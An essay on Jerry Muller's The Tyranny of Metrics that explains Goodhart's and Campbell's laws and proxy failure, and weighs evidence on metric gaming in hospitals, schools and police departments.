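# Jerry Muller's The Tyranny of Metrics and Proxy Failure in Institutions

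## What Muller argues

*The Tyranny of Metrics* (Princeton University Press, 2018), by the historian Jerry Z. Muller, is about metrics, the standardized numbers that institutions use to judge how well people work. Examples include a school's test scores, a surgeon's survival rates and a police district's count of major crimes. Muller argues that institutions often do worse when they replace the judgment of experienced people with metrics that are published and tied to rewards.

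Muller's argument concerns the gap between what institutions want and what they can count. Learning and public safety are hard to measure, so administrators count a proxy, something that stands in for the goal, such as test scores or arrests. Once careers and budgets depend on a proxy, people have reason to raise it by whatever means are easiest, and its link to the goal may weaken. This weakening is proxy failure. An economist and a psychologist had each described it before Muller, in the 1970s.

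Muller taught at the Catholic University of America in Washington and had written books on Adam Smith and on European thought about capitalism. He came to management as an outsider when he became chair of his department. As he recounts in *The quest to quantify everything undermines higher education*, the university's accreditor asked for more metrics for its "assessment". The demand had started with a federal commission under the education secretary, Margaret Spellings, which in 2006 called for more data and told the regional accreditors to put "performance outcomes" at the center of their work. Muller found that requests for statistics took time from his research, teaching and mentoring of colleagues. Some of the resulting reports were useful, such as a spreadsheet of the average grade in each course. Others went unread, and new scales for rating the department's graduates gave him no information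 beyond their grades. After he led a yearlong review of the department, which he thought worth doing, he was pressed to add more statistical appendices so that the report would not look less rigorous than those of other departments. In a 2018 interview with the website Rorotoko about *The Tyranny of Metrics*, he called all this "irritating, not shattering", but it led him to ask where the demand for numbers came from.

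### Metric fixation

Muller calls the attitude behind such demands metric fixation and defines it by three beliefs. The first is that institutions can and should replace judgment, acquired through experience and talent, with numerical indicators built on standardized data. The second is that publishing the numbers ensures that institutions do what they exist to do. The third is that people work best when rewards and penalties depend on their measured performance. The reward may be money or, as with college rankings and hospital ratings, reputation. A metric is high-stakes when pay, jobs, funding or public standing depend on it.

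An institution can act on one of these beliefs without the others. For example, a hospital may publish its death rates but pay every surgeon the same, and a company may base bonuses on figures that no outsider sees. Evidence about bonuses therefore bears on the third belief but may not bear on the second, even when Muller treats the three together.

Muller's definition of metric fixation also includes harm. *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, a review in the management magazine strategy+business, quotes his statement that metric fixation is "the persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences". By this definition, an organization that rewards a number and benefits from doing so does not have metric fixation, so no case of metric fixation could be harmless. One can still test how often, and under what conditions, rewarded and published metrics do more harm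 than good.

In his preface to the 2019 paperback of *The Tyranny of Metrics*, Muller writes that his target is a perversion of measurement, reward and transparency, and that metrics are not tyrannical by nature. He had made the same point in *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), an essay for the magazine The American Interest. There he writes that a doctor facing a rare disorder does better to rely on criteria drawn from many cases than on her own limited experience, and that standard checklists have proved their worth in airline operations and nuclear power plants. He also grants that knowing which hospitals have the highest infection rates is useful, because it can spur those hospitals to improve. He therefore accepts that publishing a metric sometimes works as its advocates hope, which is a significant concession.

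Muller argues that measurement goes wrong when the number is a poor proxy for the goal, and that the danger grows with the scale of the activity and the distance between those who measure and those who do the work. How an institution uses the number also matters. In an article adapted from the book, Muller (2018) contrasts two police departments. One consults crime reports to decide where to send its squad cars, and its officers gain nothing by falsifying them. The other promotes officers according to the rate of major crime in their district, and some of them respond by leaving crimes unrecorded or classing them as minor. This is an example of gaming, which means raising a score without serving the goal.

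### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, who served as Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, stated the first of the two laws at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had noticed fairly steady relations in past data between the quantity of money and other economic quantities, and they hoped to steer the economy by controlling how fast money grew, a policy called monetary targeting. Goodhart said that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

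Looking back on the episode in *Goodhart's Law*, Goodhart (2018) accepts that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relations anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the quantities the authorities had targeted. He quotes a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart had meant his law as a humorous aside.

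A University of Cambridge page on the law attributes the collapse to how easily financial institutions devise new types of asset. Suppose a central bank restrains one kind of deposit because spending has risen and fallen with it in the past. Without lying or breaking any rule, banks then offer their customers something similar that the official count leaves out. Growth in the counted deposits slows but spending continues, so the relation behind the policy no longer holds.

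The psychologist Donald T. Campbell wrote *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) about how to find out whether government programs work. In it he described two "pessimistic laws" in a single sentence, now known as Campbell's law. The more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, which make it less accurate. The indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", so the work itself gets worse.

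Campbell's own examples, in the 2011 reprint of his paper, illustrate the distinction. Chicago had elaborate safeguards for counting votes and very few for the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, whereas until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census. His second example, taken from the work of Jerome Skolnick, concerns the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that the police solve. Under pressure to raise it, some officers distorted the indicator by not recording a citizen's complaint until they had solved the case. Some also corrupted the justice that the indicator was supposed to monitor, by striking bargains in which a burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed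 to, including, Skolnick believed, many he had not committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He offered the laws "at least for the U.S. scene", though he also cited Soviet nail factories, which made only the largest nails when the plan set a target for weight and only the smallest when it set one for number. He did not conclude that governments should stop counting. He wanted researchers to study why some indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed hard to corrupt, and to build the same protections into others.

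The sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, in a book chapter on the history of accountability, had stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997) took this up in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the auditing of British universities, and wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examinations, which distinguish less well between students the more everyone is expected to pass them.

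This wording has blurred a real difference. Goodhart described a statistical relation that breaks down when someone uses it for control, which can happen without misconduct. Campbell described people who distort an institution because they stand to gain from a number. alexwlchan's blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* makes the same distinction and quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Most of Muller's material also fits Campbell's law better than Goodhart's. The American Interest essay quotes Campbell's law and then narrows it to cases where a single measure decides the outcome and the stakes are high. In those cases, it argues, people will satisfy the measure at the expense of goals that nobody measures. Campbell's sentence doesn't include these conditions or specify how large the effect is. Both laws describe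 tendencies, and a metric could suffer some corruption and still leave patients or pupils better off than they were without it.

Campbell probably stated his law before Goodhart stated his. Muller dates Campbell's law to 1975, and the paper is dated December 1976. But according to a note on its title page, Campbell presented a version in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. It is unclear from the note whether that version already contained the law. Jeffery Rodamar has traced earlier formulations back to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accept that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently.

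### Why metrics spread

Muller attributes the popularity of rewarded metrics, despite the damage he says they do, to a convergence of causes. He starts the American Interest essay with counts of words in printed books. Use of "accountability" begins to rise around 1965 and rises faster after 1985, when "metrics" also takes off. These counts reflect what people wrote about rather than how they ran institutions, but they identify the period he has to explain.

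Muller puts distrust first among the causes. From the 1960s on, Americans of the left and the right lost confidence in people who held authority by virtue of class or expertise, and were drawn to numbers because they seemed independent of personal opinion. He adds that members of an old upper class tend to trust their own judgment and one another's, while people who have risen into authority in a more open society feel less secure and look for criteria they can defend, if necessary in court. He concedes that some of the distrust was deserved, since schools, police departments and government agencies did employ people who were merely serving out their time, and public institutions sometimes did serve their employees before their clients.

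Muller also points to a change in who manages. Managers once rose through a single firm or field and knew its work in detail. From the 1950s, American business schools trained general managers, who were skilled in quantitative methods and could move from a car company to a government department or a university. Muller calls the underlying doctrine managerialism, the belief that all organizations are basically alike and can be run with the same tools. Managers who arrive without knowing the work need figures they can read without that knowledge, and the management consultants they hire usually know the work even less.

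Economists supplied a supporting theory, known as principal-agent theory. It studies what happens when one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on its behalf, as shareholders typically do with a chief executive. The agent has its own interests, and the principal cannot watch everything the agent does, so the problem is to design monitoring and pay that align their interests. Muller argues that the theory gave abstract form to a general suspicion of employees. Its lessons were that employees must be monitored, that outsiders must be able to read the results, and that money is the most effective motive. These are close to the second and third beliefs of metric fixation.

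In Britain the same ideas entered government as New Public Management, the practice of running public services with methods borrowed from business, such as targets and performance indicators. In 1987 Margaret Thatcher's government drew up plans to fund universities according to a set of new indicators. The historian Elie Kedourie was astonished that Conservatives would propose this. He objected that efficiency is always relative to a purpose and that a university does not have the purpose of a business. Muller places Britain at the forefront of the trend in higher education, health care and policing, and thinks consultants helped spread it to continental Europe and Asia.

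Muller also points to two economic changes. Manufacturing grew steadily more productive while teaching and medical care did not, so the relative cost of schools and hospitals rose and taxpayers asked what they were getting for their money. From the early 1980s, the electronic spreadsheet also made figures easy to tabulate.

These causes are all plausible, but Muller does not try to separate them or say how much each contributed. They also do not rule out the possibility that institutions kept some metrics because those metrics helped. His own concessions about infection rates and time-serving officials lend some support to this explanation.

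### The fields the book covers

The publisher's chapter list has seven case studies: colleges and universities, schools, medicine, policing, the military, business and finance, and philanthropy and foreign aid. Universities and medicine get about twenty-two pages each, policing and the military about six. In a short digression, Muller argues that transparency can harm performance in diplomacy, intelligence work and marriage, and he closes the book with a checklist for using metrics. He presents the case studies as illustrations and the book as a synthesis of other people's research, so his thesis is only as strong as that research.

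The 2019 preface adds cases that Muller had since come across or heard about from readers. Many of those readers told him that things were worse than he had written, although readers who write in are hardly a representative sample. In foreign aid, he reports, pressure from Congress for measurable results moved American money away from the slow work of managing water supplies through dams, irrigation and conservation rules, and toward taps and toilets, which are easy to count. Advertisers came to prefer online advertisements because they could count the clicks, and swindlers built fake websites and programs to generate fake clicks. Large foundations whose founders had grown rich in technology and finance brought the preference for measurable results into philanthropy.

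His remaining example, baseball, fits less well. Analysts worked out that teams score more through home runs than through strings of ordinary hits, so coaches taught batters to swing for home runs and accept more strikeouts. Muller complains that the game has become dull and has lost spectators. But the teams wanted runs, and the analysts had not misled them about how to score. The change hurt spectators, whose enjoyment the analysts had not set out to measure.

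## How rewarding a measure changes the work

Rewarding a metric can harm the work it measures even when nobody falsifies the numbers. It can draw effort away from unmeasured tasks and lead people to pick easy cases over hard ones. Muller and others argue that it can also weaken people's desire to do a job well for its own sake.

### Effort diversion and creaming

Effort diversion can occur when a job has several parts and an institution measures and rewards only some of them. A teacher may want pupils to learn arithmetic and to work well together, but the test covers only arithmetic. Once the school rewards test scores, the teacher has more reason to teach arithmetic. Class time is limited, so the teacher moves some of it from group work to arithmetic. The pupils learn more arithmetic and their scores rise, but they get less practice in working together. The test doesn't measure that loss,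 so administrators who look only at the scores see an improvement.

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that eye clinics in Bristol, England, had a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment, but none for follow-up visits. The clinics met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. By one estimate, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

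Creaming improves a measure by changing who gets the service. A surgeon's death rate depends partly on skill and partly on how ill the patients are, so statisticians adjust the rate for recorded differences such as age and other diseases. But a surgeon who examines a patient usually learns more than the database records. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes, but the surgeon can see that one has a far worse case. The surgeon improves the adjusted death rate by turning that patient away, without operating any better.

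Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons have a motive for creaming even when death rates are fairly adjusted for patients' risk. Most surgeons do too few operations in a year for chance to even out. If 2 percent of patients normally die, a surgeon who operates on 100 expects two deaths, and a third raises the rate by half. Bad luck that puts a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking may hurt the surgeon more than equally good luck would help, so a cautious surgeon avoids the riskiest patients.

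### The multitask model

The economists Holmström and Milgrom set out the standard mathematical model of effort diversion in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort among several tasks, and when one task is rewarded, the worker gives up more by spending time on the others. An employer who sets a bonus therefore has to consider what work it will displace. If the employer cannot measure an important task, the best bonus for a measurable one may be small, or zero. This can explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how he moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models in which employees have many tasks and firms rely heavily on tools other than money.

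In a simplified example of the trade-off, with invented numbers, a worker has 10 hours for two tasks and spends *a* hours on the first and *b* on the second. The work is worth √a + √b. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. The best division is 5 hours each, which is worth √5 + √5, or about 4.47. Suppose the worker cares equally about both tasks and chooses this split unprompted.

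The employer can measure only the first task and offers a bonus for it, which doubles the weight the worker gives it. The worker now tries to maximize 2√a + √b. This sum is largest when a little more time on either task would add the same amount, which happens when *a* is four times *b*, so the worker spends 8 hours on the first task and 2 on the second. Measured output rises from √5 to √8, a gain of 26 percent, and the employer may well think the bonus has worked. But unmeasured output falls by 37 percent, and the total value drops from 4.47 to 4.24.

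So far the worker has put in the same 10 hours, but the bonus may also make the worker put in more. If the hours are still split four to one, the work regains its original value at about 11.1 hours, and beyond that the employer gets more value than before despite the distortion. A stronger bonus requires more extra effort to offset the distortion. If it triples the weight on the measured task, the 10 hours are split 9 and 1, the value falls to 4, and the worker must put in 12.5 hours to restore the original value.

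The effect of the bonus also depends on how the worker divided the time before it. Suppose the worker had been giving the first task only 2 of the 10 hours because it seemed half as important as the second. The same bonus would then move the split to 5 and 5 and raise the value from 4.24 to 4.47, with no extra hours.

Muller's claim therefore holds when the unmeasured work matters, people were already dividing their time sensibly, and the reward brings little extra effort. It fails when people were idle or were neglecting what the metric counts. Muller concedes that some officials were merely serving out their time, and a crude target could help in a workplace like that.

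### Lost motivation

The worker in the example cared about both tasks before the bonus. If the bonus also makes the worker care half as much about the unmeasured task, the split becomes about 9.4 hours and 0.6, and the value falls to 3.83. The worker would need to work 13.6 hours in total to make up the loss. Losing motivation in this way can therefore turn a bonus that would have raised the value of the work into one that lowers it.

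*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) cites Muller among the scholars who hold that outside rewards can undermine morale in this way. The policy scholar Julian Le Grand similarly thought that targets in British public services could turn "knights", who want to serve the public, into "knaves", who serve themselves. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) suggests how this might spread. Honest managers see others gain by gaming and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, so more of them begin to game. In the English health studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target. But nobody had audited the system as a whole, and the figures do not show how many of the managers who gamed had started out honest.

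In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), Oliver Braganza simulates people who care about a shared goal but compete on a proxy, and whose successful practices spread to others. Competition alone would push everyone toward practices that serve only the proxy. People's concern for the goal limits this drift, though competition can still prevent them from pursuing the goal as they would like. If real institutions work this way, rewards that weaken people's concern for the goal also weaken a restraint on proxy failure. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in any hospital or school.

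### When proxies fail

John and colleagues try to explain proxy failure in general, from bonuses to the evolution of peacocks' tails. In their account, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the program, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

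John and colleagues argue that pressure toward proxy failure arises when a proxy has consequences for agents and they can raise it in ways that serve the goal less well or not at all. The pressure grows with the stakes. Killing rats raised the number of tails and reduced the number of rats, while breeding them raised both. Agents look for the easiest way to raise the proxy, which in practice often does little for the goal. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more such shortcuts, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

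Pressure on a proxy does not always lead to failure, and the failure is often only partial. John and colleagues chose the term "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure". Some proxies are hard to raise without advancing their goals. Others inflate, as school grades have, yet still distinguish better work from worse. Competition can also limit the damage, since a company whose bonuses reward the wrong things will lose money and may go bankrupt. Public institutions often lack this check, and John and colleagues, citing Muller, suggest that proxy failure can last longer and go further there.

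In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. He starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world consists of several features that all take resources to produce, and the proxy counts only some of them. They proved that maximizing the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources left in an uncounted feature could raise the proxy further if moved to a counted one.

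Whether this does harm depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. Maximizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. This is a loss of 1.75 for someone who started at x = 3 and y = 3, but a gain of 0.25 for someone who started at x = 2 and y = 2, because that starting point left many resources unused. Similarly, in the multitask example, a bonus can pay for itself by bringing out effort that the worker had held back.

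Neth turns the difference into a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some uncounted feature is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse than at the start. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers may benefit at first. But if its papers now have some significance, and no number of worthless papers could make up for losing it, the department will end up worse off if it keeps maximizing the count.

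The result concerns what happens in the long run when an institution pushes a proxy to its limit. Few institutions go that far, and Neth accepts that a proxy can improve matters for a while. His most practical remedy is to stop when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. Someone must therefore notice that outcomes are getting worse even as the number improves, which is difficult because people adopt proxies when they cannot measure the true goal.

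### Hospitals

American heart surgery provided an early test of the second belief in Muller's definition, that publication makes institutions do their job. In December 1990 New York began to publish each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. These "report cards" put the reputations of hospitals and surgeons at stake.

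Dranove and colleagues used records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They judged how ill patients had been before surgery by hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become healthier, so the change probably reflects which patients surgeons chose. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

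The report cards also had the benefit of making severely ill patients more likely to go to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues took teaching status as a rough sign of quality. But the harm outweighed this benefit. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them, and hospital spending rose. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because only one of two versions of the analysis showed a clear increase among sicker patients.

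Earlier researchers had found that death rates after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply once the state published them. Dranove and colleagues point out that those researchers counted only people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they accept will fall even if more heart patients die overall. Of the hospital studies, the one by Dranove and colleagues supports Muller most clearly, but it covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have improved their care later.

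England's National Health Service provides a test of targets backed by penalties. From 2001 the government gave each hospital organization, or trust, zero to three stars, based on a few key targets and some lesser ones. Managers of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs. One key target required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

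Bevan and Hood report that in 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially met the target of seeing 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure 77 percent. The gap suggests that official records overstated the hospitals' performance. But the survey figure also rose, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

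Doctors reported that hospital managers met the target by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations during the weeks when officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies.

Bevan had helped develop the star ratings, and he and Hood did not want to abandon targets. Their article on whether targets worked compares England with parts of the United Kingdom that had no star ratings. English ambulance services had long been supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but few did. After the target began to count toward the ratings, 14 of the 17 services with comparable data exceeded it. Wales had the same target without the ratings, and its service stayed at about 50 percent. Some English services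 had altered their response times, so the true gain was smaller than reported. Waits for planned hospital treatment also fell in England between 2001 and 2003, while they grew in Wales and Northern Ireland.

Shorter waits are still only a proxy for better health. The economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined whether the four-hour target changed how many patients died. By the time they studied it, missing the target also cost hospitals money. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

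The target applied to the whole country at once, so no unaffected hospitals could serve as a comparison. Gruber and colleagues instead used the large spike in patients who left emergency departments just before the four-hour mark. From the pattern of much shorter and much longer waits, they estimated how long patients would have waited, and how many would have died, without the target. They found that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent. After a year the reduction was about 3 percent. The 2023 journal version gives the same figures for waits and 30-day deaths.

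The study also found gaming. Doctors admitted about 12 percent more of these patients to hospital wards, apparently to meet the target, since the extra admissions brought no significant increase in treatment. Costs rose by about 5 percent. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target cost about $43,000 per year of life saved, if the benefit lasted only one year.

The faster care seems to have saved the lives. Deaths fell most among patients with severe conditions, whose waits had shortened most, though extra admissions were no more common among them than among other patients. When wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much. A later study of more than five million patients in England also linked delay with death. According to a HealthExec news report on long emergency waits, there was one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight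 hours after arriving.

Gruber and colleagues had to assume that staff did not pick healthier patients to hurry through. Their checks mostly support this, and the hurried patients had, if anything, slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Their method cannot detect harm to people outside the emergency department, such as someone whose operation a hospital cancelled to free up staff. But the study is strong evidence that a crude, high-stakes target can distort medical decisions and still save lives. Most ways of meeting the target also helped patients, because waiting was itself dangerous and hospitals had tolerated too much of it. Surgeons, by contrast, could improve their report cards by refusing patients, which did not help the patients they refused.

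### Schools

Wales and England both published league tables of secondary schools' examination results until 2001, when Wales stopped and England continued. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth, 2013) compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. Results in Wales fell behind England's by the equivalent of nearly two grades per pupil, totalled across the GCSE examinations pupils take at about 16. The best quarter of schools showed no significant effect. This is only limited evidence against Muller, because the league tables were based on the same examinations. English schools may have taught their pupils more, or they may have concentrated harder on examinations at the expense of other things.

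Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) avoided part of this problem in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to penalize schools that repeatedly fell short. Dee and Jacob used states that already had similar systems as the comparison group, because the law changed less there. They measured learning with a separate national test that carried no penalties for schools, so teachers had little reason to drill pupils for it. By 2007 the law had raised fourth graders' mathematics scores by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, a substantial gain for a national policy. They found no gain in fourth-grade reading, even though schools also faced penalties for low reading scores.

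Higher test scores are valuable mainly for what they lead to. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed Texas high school students from the 1990s into adulthood. The state rated schools by the share of students who passed its tests. The study compared students whose schools were close to a rating threshold with students in the same schools in years when the pressure was lower. When a school risked the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", its students scored higher, were later more likely to finish a four-year college degree, and earned more at age 25.

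Pressure to reach the higher rating of "Recognized" brought no overall benefit. Schools close to that threshold placed more of their low-scoring students in special education, which kept those students' scores out of the rating. This creaming harmed the students, who were less likely to complete college and earned less at age 25.

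## Falsified numbers and the case for professional judgment

Effort diversion and creaming change the work, but the numbers they produce are usually accurate. The pupils really can do more arithmetic, and the patients the surgeon accepts really do survive more often. Falsification makes the record inaccurate, though the work itself may not change. If a teacher corrects pupils' answer sheets after a test, the scores no longer reflect what the pupils know. Managers introduced the metric to learn how the work was going, and they can't learn that from falsified numbers.

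Falsified records can hinder police work. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) recounts a case from New York in 2002, when a man committed a string of sexual assaults in one neighborhood. Police officers, under pressure to report less crime every week, recorded the assaults as trespassing or other misdemeanors. Over two months the attacker grew bolder, and nobody saw the pattern. A detective found the misfiled complaints only after the man was arrested and confessed.

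### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

People who falsify records try to hide it, so researchers have to infer how common it is. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), did this for Chicago's public schools, using pupils' answers to each question on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or administrators.

The first sign was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a loss the next year, since the pupils had not learned the material behind the first gain. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class by its gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. They added the square of this year's rank to the square of 1 minus next year's rank. A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.60, for a score of about 1.06.

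The second sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that missed easy questions and got hard ones right. In honest classrooms the two signs are nearly unrelated. If they were unrelated everywhere, about 0.25 percent of classes would fall in the top 5 percent on both, but 1.1 percent did on a given subject test. Taking all the subjects together and allowing for coincidence, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected the change less than 60 percent of the time.

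In 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the official test. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading over the year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest the gain shrank to 12.6. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains, which were 20.6 points on the official test and 21.1 on the retest. Their teachers had apparently taught them a great deal, so it would have been unfair to dismiss all the high scores as fraud.

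Cheating also depended on the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it later began holding back pupils who missed minimum scores. Across all classrooms, the rise in cheating was too small to distinguish from chance. But in classes well below average, each policy raised the likelihood of cheating by about half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 percent. Higher-scoring classes, where the policies posed little threat, showed no significant change. This fits Campbell's law, and it places the corruption fairly precisely among people whom an honest result could harm.

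### Police crime figures

Records can be false even when nobody meant to falsify them. In 2014 the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, then called HMIC, compared the crimes reported to all 43 police forces with those the forces had recorded. HMIC's *Crime Recording: Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimates that police were failing to record 19 percent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33 percent for violence and 26 percent for sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 about rapes.

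These figures support Muller's account of police officers hiding crimes to meet targets less strongly than they appear to. The inspectors searched for hard evidence that performance pressure had led to dishonest manipulation and found relatively little. Many officers alleged such manipulation in an online survey, but none came forward with proof. Several forces did admit that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past. HMIC blamed the failures mainly on weak leadership and supervision, and on officers who did not know the recording rules. Targets probably contributed, but the inspection cannot show how much.

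Recording has since improved a great deal. The same inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, reported in *How effectively do the police record crime?* (August 2025) that forces recorded 94.8 percent of reported crime in 2023–25, up from 80.5 percent in 2014. They still failed to record about 285,000 crimes a year. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees British official statistics, also concluded that recording had become more accurate. The improvement makes crime trends harder to interpret. Police recorded 66.9 percent of reported violence in 2014 and 93.6 percent in 2023–25, so recorded violence would have risen by 40 percent even if the public had reported the same amount.

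During these years inspectors audited each force and graded it, from "outstanding" to "inadequate". The grade is itself a metric, and a force's reputation depends partly on it. HMICFRS attributes part of the improvement to changes in the rules and to a national program on sexual offences, so the effect of the grades is uncertain. But all four forces first graded inadequate in the latest round had improved when the inspectors returned. The grade would be hard for a force to fake, because outsiders check the original reports.

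The best-known police metrics in the United States come from CompStat, a system the New York Police Department introduced in 1994. Senior officers question local commanders, often harshly, about the crime figures for their areas, and the commanders press their own officers for results. Many other cities copied the system.

Eckhouse uses a simple model to show how this may affect an honest officer's work. The officer can idle, make minor arrests that are certain to produce a number, or pursue a long investigation that may come to nothing. A supervisor can't tell a stalled investigation from idleness. In an example with invented numbers, the officer values idling at 21, the investigation at 20 and minor arrests at 16. The officer loses 10 if a supervisor checks and finds no results, and the investigation has a 40 percent chance of having produced some.

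Without checks, the officer idles. If the supervisor checks half the time, idling carries an expected penalty of 5 and is worth 16. The investigation sometimes succeeds, so its expected penalty is only 3. It is worth 17, and the officer chooses it. If the supervisor always checks, the value of idling falls to 11 and that of the investigation to 14, and the officer switches to minor arrests. Some monitoring therefore gets the officer to do the most valuable work, but more monitoring drives the officer away from it. Heavy monitoring also makes falsifying a record attractive, because a false record, like a minor arrest, gives a guaranteed result.

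Eckhouse tested the model by comparing 47 large American police departments before and after they adopted CompStat, over 23 years. Outside New York, adoption was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests a year in each city for minor offenses such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, about 12 percent of the number in a typical city. Serious crime did not fall. Manipulation is unlikely to explain this result, since it tends to lower recorded crime.

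The study also found signs of manipulation. Police can mark a reported crime as "unfounded", meaning they concluded it did not happen, which removes it from the crime count. Eckhouse reasoned that officers could do this more easily with rape reports than with others, because many people wrongly believe that false reports of rape are common. After departments adopted CompStat, the share of rapes marked unfounded rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 6.8 percent, an increase of 28 percent. The shares for murder and car theft barely changed, so better record-keeping in general is unlikely to explain the rise. Other kinds of manipulation don't show up in national data, so this figure is probably a minimum.

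Cities chose when to adopt CompStat, so another change at about the same time could account for some of these results. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies* defends the system, crediting it with a 77 percent fall in crime in New York. Eckhouse's comparison across cities is better evidence, because one city's decline cannot show what would have happened without CompStat. Still, research on small and medium-sized departments has linked CompStat to some reduction in crime, so the question remains open. Doubts about the figures themselves also persist. In July 2026, Brown's *D.C. Inspector General Finds Decade of Failures in MPD Crime Reporting Controls* reported that an official inquiry had found significant inaccuracies in the Washington police's crime data.

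### Body counts in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, American units reported how many enemy soldiers they had killed, and their superiors used the total, known as the body count, to judge both the units and the progress of the war. The totals made the war appear to be going well. *Obsessive Measurement Disorder*, Sullivan's favorable review of Muller's book, uses this example to show that poor measurement misleads the people who ordered it.

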